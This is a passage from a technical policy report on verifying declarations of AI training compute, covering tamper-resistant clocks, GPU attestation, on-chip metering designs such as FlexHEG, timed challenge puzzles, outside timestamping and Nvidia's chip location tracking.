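The slower passive mode is easily fast enough for a program that records training once an hour, since 27,000 cycles take about 27 microseconds on this board. But Nasrullah and Anwar assume an attacker with less control than an operator would have. They assume that the machine starts up securely, and that the attacker takes over the operating system only afterwards, has no physical access, wants to stay hidden, and cannot analyse the program's code in detail. An operator has the machine in its own building,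 controls how it starts, and may have written the training software.

Timeguard takes its time from the board's own counter, and its design does not include synchronisation with an outside clock. The co-design would add this synchronisation. It would also make a direct reading safe without a watchdog, because the operating system could not block or falsify it.

Later work has taken up parts of the idea. *Trusted Timing Services for Untrusted Cloud-Edge Systems* (Anwar, 2025), a conference talk, presented a "processor clock" with passive and active modes like Timeguard's. In Keyfort, the RISC-V toolkit by Wilde and colleagues, small firmware controls a counter, but there is no synchronisation co-processor.

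### Weaknesses the co-design would remove

If the hardware worked as described, it would deal with most of the software weaknesses in today's clocks. Power-saving features could not change the counter's rate. Administrators, drivers and hypervisors could not change the count, the frequency or the date that a program reads. A fault in TEE software would no longer endanger the only trustworthy clock on the machine.

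The best argument for the co-design is that it blocks the easiest ways to falsify a clock. Today an operator can mislead a whole cluster by changing the time on one server. With the co-design, the length of a run would come from each machine's own counter, so changing a time server would not affect it. To make the June 20 run look three weeks shorter, the operator would have to slow the crystals by about 19%. The operator would have to do this on every server whose readings the verifier collected, and the cluster's 20,000 accelerators would fill 2,500 servers if each held eight. Ansari's argument about the cost of altering thousands of chips one at a time would then apply to clocks as well.

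Some weaknesses would remain, though most of them are less serious for a declaration than for the systems that Nasrullah and Anwar had in mind:

- **The crystal's surroundings.** Heat would still change the rate of a counter that no software can write to. The survey suggests adapting an existing laser sensor, which looks for irregularities in the clock signal, to protect the crystal too.
- **Faulty calculations.** A processor with too little voltage can make arithmetic errors, and each program would still calculate the date on an ordinary processor. These errors would mostly make individual timestamps less certain, which hardly affects a total.
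- **Delayed messages.** The operator could still hold messages back, but a co-processor that rejected slow replies could keep the error to a few seconds.
- **Blocked synchronisation.** The counter would keep running without outside messages, and only the crystal's ordinary drift would affect the date.

On an ordinary server, the operator controls whether the software rejects slow replies. A co-processor that the operator could not alter would reject them reliably, so its value to a verifier would go beyond its effect on precision.

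Nasrullah and Anwar do not specify whether the counter should keep its value when the machine loses power. If the counter reset to zero, an operator could leave the machine without a date by blocking synchronisation after a restart.

### What a declaration would still need

The co-design would help with some of the uses of time in a declaration much more than with others.

| Use | What the co-design would supply | What would still be missing |
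|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | A count at a known rate from start to end | A reliable record of restarts |
| Reporting period | The calendar date | Assurance that the co-processor's outside source is honest |
| Freshness | Nothing essential | A signed reply to the verifier's nonce |
| Order of events | The order on one machine, and across machines if they are synchronised | Protection against later changes to the record |
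| Double counting | Start and end times for each job | The identity of each accelerator and evidence of its work |

The co-design does not include a signed record, which several of the missing items require. It is designed to give a program the correct time on a machine whose operating system may be hostile, and the program can trust that time because it reads the hardware directly. A remote verifier, however, receives only what the program or its owner sends, and the owner could run a different program that ignores the registers and records another date.

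Attestation could close this gap if a program in a TEE read the counter and signed the result. That would put the recording program back inside the TEE, which Nasrullah and Anwar wanted to avoid, but for a single small program the extra trusted code would be a modest drawback.

A time-stamping authority is a service that signs a document together with the current time. Normally, both the person who requests the signature and the person who later checks it have to trust the authority, its clock and its security. In *Trusted and Transparent Time-Stamping Through TEEs and Network Time Security*, Nießen and Paverd (2026) instead run the service in TEEs and connect it to a publicly known set of secure time sources. Their signatures are meant for outsiders to check, as a declaration requires. Such a signature proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the dates inside the record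 are true.

### Who controls the firmware and the co-processor

Nasrullah and Anwar trust a machine's firmware and co-processor but not its operating system, which an intruder may have taken over. Their survey includes one dishonest owner, who sets back the date on a device before signing a contract. But their recommendations do not explain how to keep an owner from controlling the trusted parts, and they let system designers configure the firmware as they need.

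When the operator is the suspect, the clock's reliability depends on those trusted parts. Wilde and colleagues point out that on RISC-V processors, firmware with the highest privileges can set the counter to any value. Depending on how the chip is built, firmware may therefore be able to write to a counter that "software" cannot. This would also bring back the problem of scale, because an operator able to install altered firmware could install it on all 2,500 servers without touching the crystals.

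The Time Card shows how far normal practice is from what a verifier would need. Its driver lets the host computer load a new configuration into the FPGA that calculates the time. Facebook presents "full control to the engineers maintaining the device" as an advantage, which it is for a company that wants accurate clocks. In a compute declaration, however, those engineers work for the party whose clock the verifier has to check.

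In Keyfort, the design by Wilde and colleagues, the firmware provider builds the security monitor instead of the device's owner, which suits a suspicious verifier better. This works in a car because the manufacturer collects the fees and wants an honest record of use. A data centre may have no such independent party. Facebook's engineers designed the Time Card themselves, and an operator that designs its own servers could be both the manufacturer and the party being verified.

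A verifier could accept the co-design's clock if an independent manufacturer signed the firmware and the co-processor's configuration, the machine refused to run any other version, and attestation showed which versions were running. The verifier would then trust the manufacturer instead of the operator. Nasrullah and Anwar do not specify any of these conditions, but their design does not rule them out.

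## Tying the clock to the work accelerators do

A verifier with a perfect clock could still receive a false total. Suppose the 20,000 accelerators did train from March 1 to May 30, as the record states. If the operator leaves 5,000 of them out of the record, the declaration omits about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, slightly more than in the three hidden weeks of the June 20 case. The operator could also list every chip but understate how much computation each one performed.

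A useful record must link the time to a particular chip and to an accurate measure of that chip's activity. It is safest for one protected component to read the clock and the activity meter together and sign both values with the chip's identity. If separate components supply the values, whoever assembles the record could pair a meter reading from one moment with the time from another.

A meter that nobody can reset also reveals operations left out between one record and the next. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, a chip performs about $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 90 days and $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ in 111. If its meter starts at $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ on March 1, it reaches $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ on May 30 and $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ on June 20. If the run continues until June 20 but the operator submits the May 30 reading as its end, the chip's next record will start at $5.8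 \times 10^{21}$, leaving a gap of $0.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The operator could attribute those operations to another job but could not remove them from the meter's count.

### What accelerators can attest in late 2026

Nobody has shown that current accelerators can produce such a record. Monfared and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the Nvidia H100 has neither a sealed log nor counters that the host cannot falsify. They also wrote that attestation tools verify a workload's origin and its isolation from other programs, but not how it uses the hardware. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends a TEE from the host processor to the GPU, but Monfared and colleagues do not consider resource accounting guaranteed even in that mode.

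Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* is consistent with this, describing attestation as a check of identity and "security posture", which roughly means whether the device is genuine and correctly configured. An idle GPU could pass that check as easily as one that had trained a model for a month. On Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia fuses the signing key into the chip and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host.

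Nvidia has made more progress on the number of GPUs that one protected system can include. On eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems, it now protects all the GPUs and their four switches together, and attestation measures the configuration of both. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads and so suited only small, single-GPU checks, but that is out of date. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for another of its confidential computing products also list the newer B200 in single-GPU and multi-GPU form. Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so at that scale. Nvidia lists the platform's chips as in full production.

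| System | GPUs protected together | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

Protected training is also practical enough to measure. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested both training and inference (running a finished model) inside a TEE on B200s.

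Large training runs still need many such systems. The 20,000 accelerators in the example would fill 278 Vera Rubin racks or 2,500 eight-GPU servers, and the verifier would have to combine the evidence from all of them. The abstract of a June 2026 talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, said that attesting even dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge, and mentioned an Nvidia solution for several machines at once. Such attestation could help a verifier confirm which chips worked together, but the verifier would need another source for a count of their operations.

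One source could be the software itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads. A temporary key then signs the code and data that the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check what ran, and could estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, without a counter.

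This evidence has two gaps. The developer could run other software that keeps no such record, and the dates would come from whichever clock the logging program reads.

### Signed measurements and adapted counters

O'Gara and colleagues propose that meters, ideally controlled by a TEE, record a chip's activity and that the chip sign the readings as it would in ordinary attestation. The resulting certificate could show the size of a workload or the number of hours the chip was active.

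Signing is the easier part because chips already have the components for it. A signature cannot correct a false reading, so the proposal depends on the secure meter and a protected path between the meter and the signing module.

Designers also have to choose what to measure. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Clock cycles by themselves are a poor measure of training compute, since a chip can use just as many while waiting for data. Measuring several quantities makes a report harder to falsify. If a chip reported half the expected arithmetic but the usual energy use and memory traffic, the operator would have to explain the difference.

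Adapting the performance counters already on AI chips would be the cheapest option. Ansari notes that designers could add a limit to the counters, set by a licence, but considers this the weakest option against a dishonest operator, who can already access the counters through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate. The provider is often a different company from the developer, so it has less reason to falsify the count, but there is no separate provider when a developer owns its cluster.

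In an earlier proposal, firmware controls the count. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes chips that stop working unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. Each licence names one chip and allows a set number of clock cycles. The firmware subtracts cycles as the chip runs and halts the chip when none remain. Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last about 5.8 days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

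Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long a chip is in use. AI chips probably contain several hardware clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. If their readings differed, the chip could discard the rest of its allowance. This would detect a change to one clock, but not a change that slowed all of them equally.

A cycle allowance also does not show when the operator used it. Owners could save licences for later, as Petrie acknowledges. O'Gara and colleagues suggest fixing this with a real-time clock, which would let a licence expire on a set date.

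### Licence checks throughout the chip

Firmware on one chip gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead places thousands of small, independent "security blocks" across each accelerator. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and stops performing it without recent permission:

1. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
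2. The block generates a random nonce, which the operator passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
4. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be barely enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even if the blocks were twice as large, they would take up only about 1% of the chip.

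The blocks have no calendar clock, but the authoriser can date each licence with its own clock. If it issues a licence on June 1 in reply to a new nonce, the operations that licence allows must happen after it was issued. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block each day, which would give the authoriser a fairly detailed series of dates. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 accelerators with 1,000 blocks each would need 40 million licences a day.

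These licences set an upper limit on a chip's work, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. An operator could collect an allowance in June and use it in July if the chip stayed on. The blocks also count their own operations, which may be routing decisions instead of FLOP, so someone would need a reliable way to convert the count to FLOP. A block stores only the authoriser's public key, so it has no private key to sign a record of what it did. Petrie designed the blocks to prevent unauthorised use, and they suit that purpose better than supporting a declaration.

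### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, come closest to providing the record a verifier needs. Petrie and Aarne combine a small "guarantee processor", which monitors an accelerator and signs statements about its work, with an enclosure that protects both from tampering. In the version they favour, a component called an interlock sits where data enters and leaves the accelerator. Designers could build the interlock into a network card without redesigning the accelerator.

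The interlocks count the operations behind a model across the whole cluster:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the accelerator works, the interlock adds the operations to its count.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data.
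4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a cluster with a million sources would be about 30 megabytes.

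This would expose the 5,000 accelerators left out of the record in the example at the start of this section, because their counts would stay attached to their results. An operator could try to avoid that by passing off an earlier run's results as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve incoming data, or that the system accept it only after a long delay. With a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ by restarting. To enforce the delay, someone outside the cluster would have to confirm when the data first existed.

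Petrie and Aarne describe how to add operation counts together more fully than how to obtain them. They assume that the interlock has access to its own accelerator's operation count, and suggest performance counters, the program code or power use as possible sources. If the interlock relied on counters that the host could reset, the log could contain a false count even if nobody had tampered with the log itself.

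### How far the designs specify a clock

The proposals say much more about counting work than about dating it.

| Design | Measure of activity | Provision for time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed activity measurements | Operations, cycles or hours in use | A real-time clock as a separate component, with one possible design |
| Adapted performance counters | Operations, data transfers and power | Totals without dates |
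| Firmware licences | Clock cycles | A comparison of several hardware clocks |
| Petrie's security blocks | Operations allowed by a licence | Nonces, which the authoriser can date |
| FlexHEG | Operations by each accelerator | A "reliable real-time clock" as a requirement |

FlexHEG has the most direct requirement for a clock. Petrie and Aarne include "accurate timekeeping" among their design goals and want the guarantee processor to have access to a reliable real-time clock. But their development plan doesn't list a clock among the features the processor should have, which include a random number generator and enough memory for months of logs. The operation log entries they describe contain session numbers and counts but no times. A guarantee processor could date the certificates it signs if it had a clock that the operator could not set.

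Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee processor use a cycle counter instead of the clock for one task, deciding when an accelerator has gone too long without a new licence. They note that an operator could save up cycles by leaving a chip unused, so the counter would not enforce a calendar deadline.

An ordinary crystal clock would be accurate enough for a compute declaration. At the usual drift of 20 parts per million, it gains or loses about ten and a half minutes a year. If a manufacturer set it once, and the backup battery that O'Gara and colleagues propose never failed, it would still be within an hour of the correct time after five years. It would not depend on time messages that pass through the operator's network.

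The difficult questions concern control. A complete specification must state who may set the clock, what happens when the battery fails, and how a verifier would detect tampering with the crystal. It must also require the processor to read the clock and the meter together. These requirements don't call for a new kind of clock, but a verifier cannot assume that a "reliable real-time clock" meets them.

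### How long the hardware would take

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four levels from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The rating means the technology is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari gives the same rating to FlexHEG's verifiable claims and Petrie's off-switches. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power use, which can only approximate a count of operations.

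Ansari cites the 2024 CNAS report's estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering. Sufficiently widespread deployment would take another four years. If the firms began at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by a different method. They allow one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for chips with that hardware to replace older ones in frontier training. They think a separate FlexHEG component could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing machines. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 so that the hardware would be in the data centres now under construction. A year after their report, Ansari still placed the design at the research stage.

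These estimates assume that chip firms choose to develop the hardware. Ansari also warns that governments can require it only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before development is finished.

### Stolen keys and tamper evidence

Any design that signs records fails if someone copies the private key. Physical attacks published in 2025 extracted attestation keys from the TEEs of server processors. With a stolen key, the thief can sign any date, count, serial number or nonce, and the verifier's checks will succeed. Records dated before the theft are also in doubt, unless the verifier received them before it happened.

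Vendors do not promise to prevent this. Monfared and colleagues report that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its H100 confidential computing mode is meant to withstand, and that other researchers have broken the mode at low cost. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari describes the exclusion as common in confidential computing. In a compute declaration, however, the possible attacker owns the building and so has physical access to the hardware.

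The number of keys an operator must steal depends partly on what the verifier checks. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine chip, one stolen key could support any number of false records. The operator must steal far more keys if each chip has its own and the verifier expects a separate signature from each of 20,000 registered chips.

Hardware can also be designed so that trying to steal the key destroys it. O'Gara and colleagues describe deriving a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip's enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key or sign with it. Petrie and Aarne caution that someone might still read the key while the chip is using it, and suggest sensors as an additional defence.

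Strong enclosures already exist for small security modules. Petrie and Aarne found four devices from IBM and Private Machines that have the highest rating under the American standard for such modules, and they found no published attack on any of them. Accelerators are harder to enclose, because a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat and large clusters need frequent repairs.

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to alter it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an alteration. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification. A declaration concerns past work, so the verifier only needs to learn whether someone has interfered with the evidence. Preventing a forbidden run would require stronger hardware that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

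The protection needed depends on the adversary. Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mainly through software. Against them, signed firmware and a meter that administrators cannot reset would remove the easiest methods, and seals would add a risk that tampering is discovered. If the clock and meter were inside the sealed enclosure and accepted no commands from the administrator, the operator would have to break the seal to change them.

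Ansari thinks well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions could use commercially available tools to attack the small cryptographic circuits in Petrie's blocks, though only on selected chips. A single enclosure is easier to strengthen, but breaking it gives access to everything inside. Tamper evidence also works only if someone inspects the hardware, which a permissive jurisdiction might not allow.

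A state could analyse or edit individual chips in specialised laboratories. Ansari considers this too expensive to repeat across thousands, and worries more about a state inserting a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would leave no broken seal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that inspectors randomly select finished devices and examine them in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one altered device. With 20,000 altered devices, the chance would be almost 100%, although inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

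Aarne and Petrie also doubt that rival states would accept existing commercial security designs. Chip companies hurry to release products, and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. States might agree on an open design, or put two processors from different blocs in each device and require their outputs to match. Those outputs could include a clock reading, but each processor would need its own time source, because an error in a shared source would affect both readings and they would still match.

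### What developers would have to reveal

Developers have reasons to resist such hardware even if they intend to declare honestly. Records of chip activity could reveal trade secrets to a regulator, or to anyone who stole the regulator's data. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments and militaries would be even more reluctant, because their AI work is sensitive. They also warn that leaks could intensify competition by showing developers what their rivals have achieved.

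In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies access private voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar scepticism towards monitoring AI chips unless the hardware has strong protections against government abuse.

Several of their replies involve limiting the data that leaves the chip. The rules could apply only to high-end data-centre accelerators, and each report could contain only the values that the regulator needs. FlexHEG goes further by checking the workload locally. Its guarantee processor could sign a certificate that a run stayed below $10^{26}$ FLOP without revealing the model, the data or even the exact total. Publishing the design of the monitoring hardware would let developers confirm that it collected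 nothing else.

An hourly record would also reveal when a cluster failed, how long repairs took and perhaps when a new model was nearly ready. A declaration doesn't need that much detail. Rounding the start and end to the nearest day would change the measured length of a 90-day run by at most about 1%, and it would not affect a total taken from operation counters. Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving regulators detailed logs only after a set delay, or keeping the logs on site for use after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

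Another of O'Gara and colleagues' replies is harder to reconcile with verification. They would ideally have information shared only with the hardware owner's knowledge and consent. Informing the owner causes no difficulty, but requiring consent would let an operator withhold the records that show undeclared work. An agreement could let the operator refuse and treat the refusal as a failure to verify. The verifier would also need a list of the operator's chips and a continuous meter reading from each, since otherwise nobody outside the company would know that a record was missing.

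Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. The tension is milder for a compute total than for most facts about a model, because chip identities, operation counts and approximate dates reveal little about how the model works. It increases when the verifier wants to know what the operations were for. A local check could determine this without exposing the code, but both sides would have to trust the processor that ran it.

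## Timing and records kept outside the operator's control

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's clock by timing events on its own clock, or by comparing the declaration with records that another organisation keeps, such as a cloud provider's invoices or an electricity company's meter readings. This evidence is usually less precise than a signed operation count from each accelerator would be. But much of it is available now, and an operator who gave a false end date would have to explain why the outside records don't match it.

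### Challenges timed by the verifier

In a challenge-response test, the verifier sends a task along with the nonce, and the answer depends on both. A correct answer shows that some processor did the work between the request and the reply, which the verifier times on its own clock. If the challenge leaves at 12:00:00 and the answer arrives at 12:00:19, the work took place within those 19 seconds, whatever the operator's clocks show.

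The delay can also indicate whether the chip was busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues designed four tests based on this idea that don't rely on the GPU's resettable counters. Three use puzzles that occupy different parts of the GPU, and the fourth checks whether a block of data is still in the GPU's memory.

In the hash puzzle, the GPU must try one input after another until it finds one whose hash is below a target value. The verifier can check the answer by computing a single hash. If the GPU tries $R$ inputs per second and each has a probability $p$ of success, the average solving time is $1/(Rp)$ seconds. The hash function, Argon2id, needs a lot of memory, so passing the puzzle to a different kind of processor would be inefficient.

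The sequential puzzle uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes many steps to complete but few to check. The GPU takes a number $g$ and squares it $T$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number $N$:

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding processors does not speed up a single chain. (Anyone who knew the prime factors of $N$ could take a shortcut, so the operator must not know them.) To show that the answer is right, the GPU also returns

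$$\pi = g^{\lfloor 2^T/q \rfloor} \bmod N$$

where $q$ is a prime number derived from a hash of the puzzle and its answer. The verifier computes $r$, the remainder when $2^T$ is divided by $q$, and checks that $\pi^q \cdot g^r$ gives $y$. This works because $q \cdot \lfloor 2^T/q \rfloor + r = 2^T$. The GPU solves many of these puzzles at once to keep its general-purpose cores busy.

The matrix puzzle occupies the tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The GPU multiplies two large matrices, $A$ and $B$, and returns the product $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $v$ and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing this check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the size used in the experiments, five checks take roughly 2,000 times fewer arithmetic operations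 than the multiplication. Rounding can make $A(Bv)$ and $Cv$ differ slightly even when the GPU multiplies correctly, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance or require exact whole-number arithmetic.

In the memory test, the verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. It sends a nonce at unpredictable moments, and the GPU must compute a hash that requires reading the data in an irregular order. If the operator has moved the data into the host's memory to make room for another program, the GPU takes longer to read it.

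### Results on idle and busy GPUs

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and sequential puzzles on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory, and the other two tests on an H100. They then repeated the tests while the same GPU was running a language model.

| Average time per puzzle | Hash puzzle (T4) | Sequential puzzle (T4) | Matrix puzzle (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 19.0 s | 5.1 s | 2.3 s |
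| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 33.3 s | 6.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 51.6 s | 9.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Llama 2, 12 GB | Not tested | 6.0 s | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | Not tested | Not tested | 4.7 s |

The averages for the hash puzzle come from 300 solutions in each condition, and those for the sequential puzzle come from 100 runs. Every language model slowed the GPU's answers, but the difference is easier to see in an average than in a single reply because solving a hash puzzle depends on luck. In a separate series of 1,000 puzzles on an idle T4, the average was 18.8 seconds, but half the solutions took less than 13.2. The times follow an exponential distribution, so an idle GPU would take longer than 33 seconds on about one puzzle in six.

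A verifier therefore has to add up the times of several puzzles. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least about 20, and give a limit for the total:

$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda}$$

Here $S_n$ is the total time for $n$ puzzles, $\lambda$ is the number of solutions per second an idle GPU is expected to find, and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the verifier will accept. The $\chi^2$ value comes from a standard statistical table. With 20 puzzles, an average of 19 seconds per puzzle on an idle GPU, and a 5% false alarm rate, the limit on $S_n$ is about 530 seconds.

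If the times are still exponentially distributed when the GPU is busy, a T4 running TinyLlama would stay under that limit about 18% of the time, and one running Qwen2.5-7B less than 1% of the time. These figures follow from the published averages. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden job.

The sequential puzzle's running time varies far less. Over 100 runs with about a million squarings each, the puzzle took 5.22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the number of squarings roughly doubled the time. But the delay a hidden job causes does not indicate the job's size. Of the three models tested with this puzzle, Llama 2 used the most memory but caused the smallest delay, because the puzzle competes only for the general-purpose cores and the models use those cores to different degrees.

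The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to training because of the circuits it uses, but its baseline is uncertain. At the same difficulty and matrix size, the idle average was 1.3 seconds in one experiment and 2.3 in another. That gap exceeds the delay TinyLlama caused, so a verifier would need a reliable idle measurement from the same set-up to interpret a slow answer.

In the memory test, random data filled 60 of an H100's 96 gigabytes of memory. Across 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. This difference was easy to detect remotely because the network delay was about 25 milliseconds and varied by only about one millisecond. The test would miss any program that fits in the remaining 36 gigabytes, as TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B both did. A 48-gigabyte model did not fit, so it forced some of the test data out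 of the GPU and noticeably delayed the answer.

Monfared and colleagues measured power use over ten minutes while a language model was running. They describe the extra power for the three puzzles as "non-trivial", and the puzzles also noticeably slowed the model because they ran continuously. The memory test used hardly any extra power and hardly slowed the model, since it ran only at random moments within two-minute periods. But it took up more than 60% of the GPU's memory, which a developer training a large model could not spare.

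The tests work better on accelerators that are supposed to be idle than on ones working on a declared run. Suppose the developer in the June 20 case says its cluster has been idle since May 30. If the verifier sends puzzles on June 5 and the answers are consistently slow, the chips are probably in use. If the developer instead says the chips are running a finished model for customers, the verifier should expect slow answers, and the tests cannot distinguish that work from continued training.

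Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs", and their experiments support no more than that. They tested single GPUs running trained models, but not training or a large cluster. They also could not identify individual chips. Small rounding differences reveal which type of GPU solved a problem, but two H100s produce the same differences, so an operator could substitute one for the other undetected. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they want to exclude other types of hardware, but it would be a serious gap for a verifier trying to check chips against a list of 20,000 serial numbers.

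### Timestamps from an outside authority

Puzzles provide evidence about the moment of the test. For records of past work, a verifier could use established timestamping protocols, which prevent anyone from backdating a document.

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets the rules for time-stamping authorities. The user sends the authority only the hash of a record, not the record itself, and the authority signs the hash together with the time. Anyone who later receives the record can compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. If the two match, the record existed by the stated time, provided that the authority's clock was accurate and its key was secure.

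Roughtime, a protocol first developed at Google, gives a machine the current time with evidence that the reply is fresh. The machine sends a nonce, and the server signs it with the time and a margin of uncertainty. The machine can derive its next nonce from that reply and send it to a different server, which proves that the second reply came after the first. If a server gives a time inconsistent with that order, its signed reply is evidence of the error.

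Neither protocol shows what a chip did between timestamps. A developer could get a timestamp on May 30 for a log that marks training as finished, then keep the accelerators running until June 20.

Outside timestamps are more useful against later changes. Someone who copies a chip's private key in July can sign a false record dated May, but cannot get an outside timestamp from May for it.

Some proposals for governing compute include similar elements. Monfared and colleagues put a trusted timestamp into each puzzle, without specifying a protocol. Ansari summarises a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which firmware on the chip regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The firmware hashes each copy and either stores the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the arrival time shows that those weights existed by then, the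 same kind of guarantee that RFC 3161 offers.

A dated hash of the weights is better evidence than a dated log. If the developer's final model matches a hash that reached the server on May 30, the training that produced it must have ended by that date. The verifier would need access to the final weights to check the match, and it would still not know how many chips were used or when they started. Any later fine-tuning would change the weights, so the developer would have to account for that work separately.

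### Location checks on Nvidia's chips

The timing test closest to widespread use is the location check, in which a server times a chip's signed reply. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years, using software alone. The result depends on the chip's private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies keeping the key secret as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another place.

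Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers track the performance of their chips across data centres, which could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The aim was to help prevent smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

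Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) adds that Nvidia will send inspectors. Udinmwen describes the tracking as "hardware-level", but EconoTimes describes Fleet Intelligence as software that the cloud companies install.

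Legislation could make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three options in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

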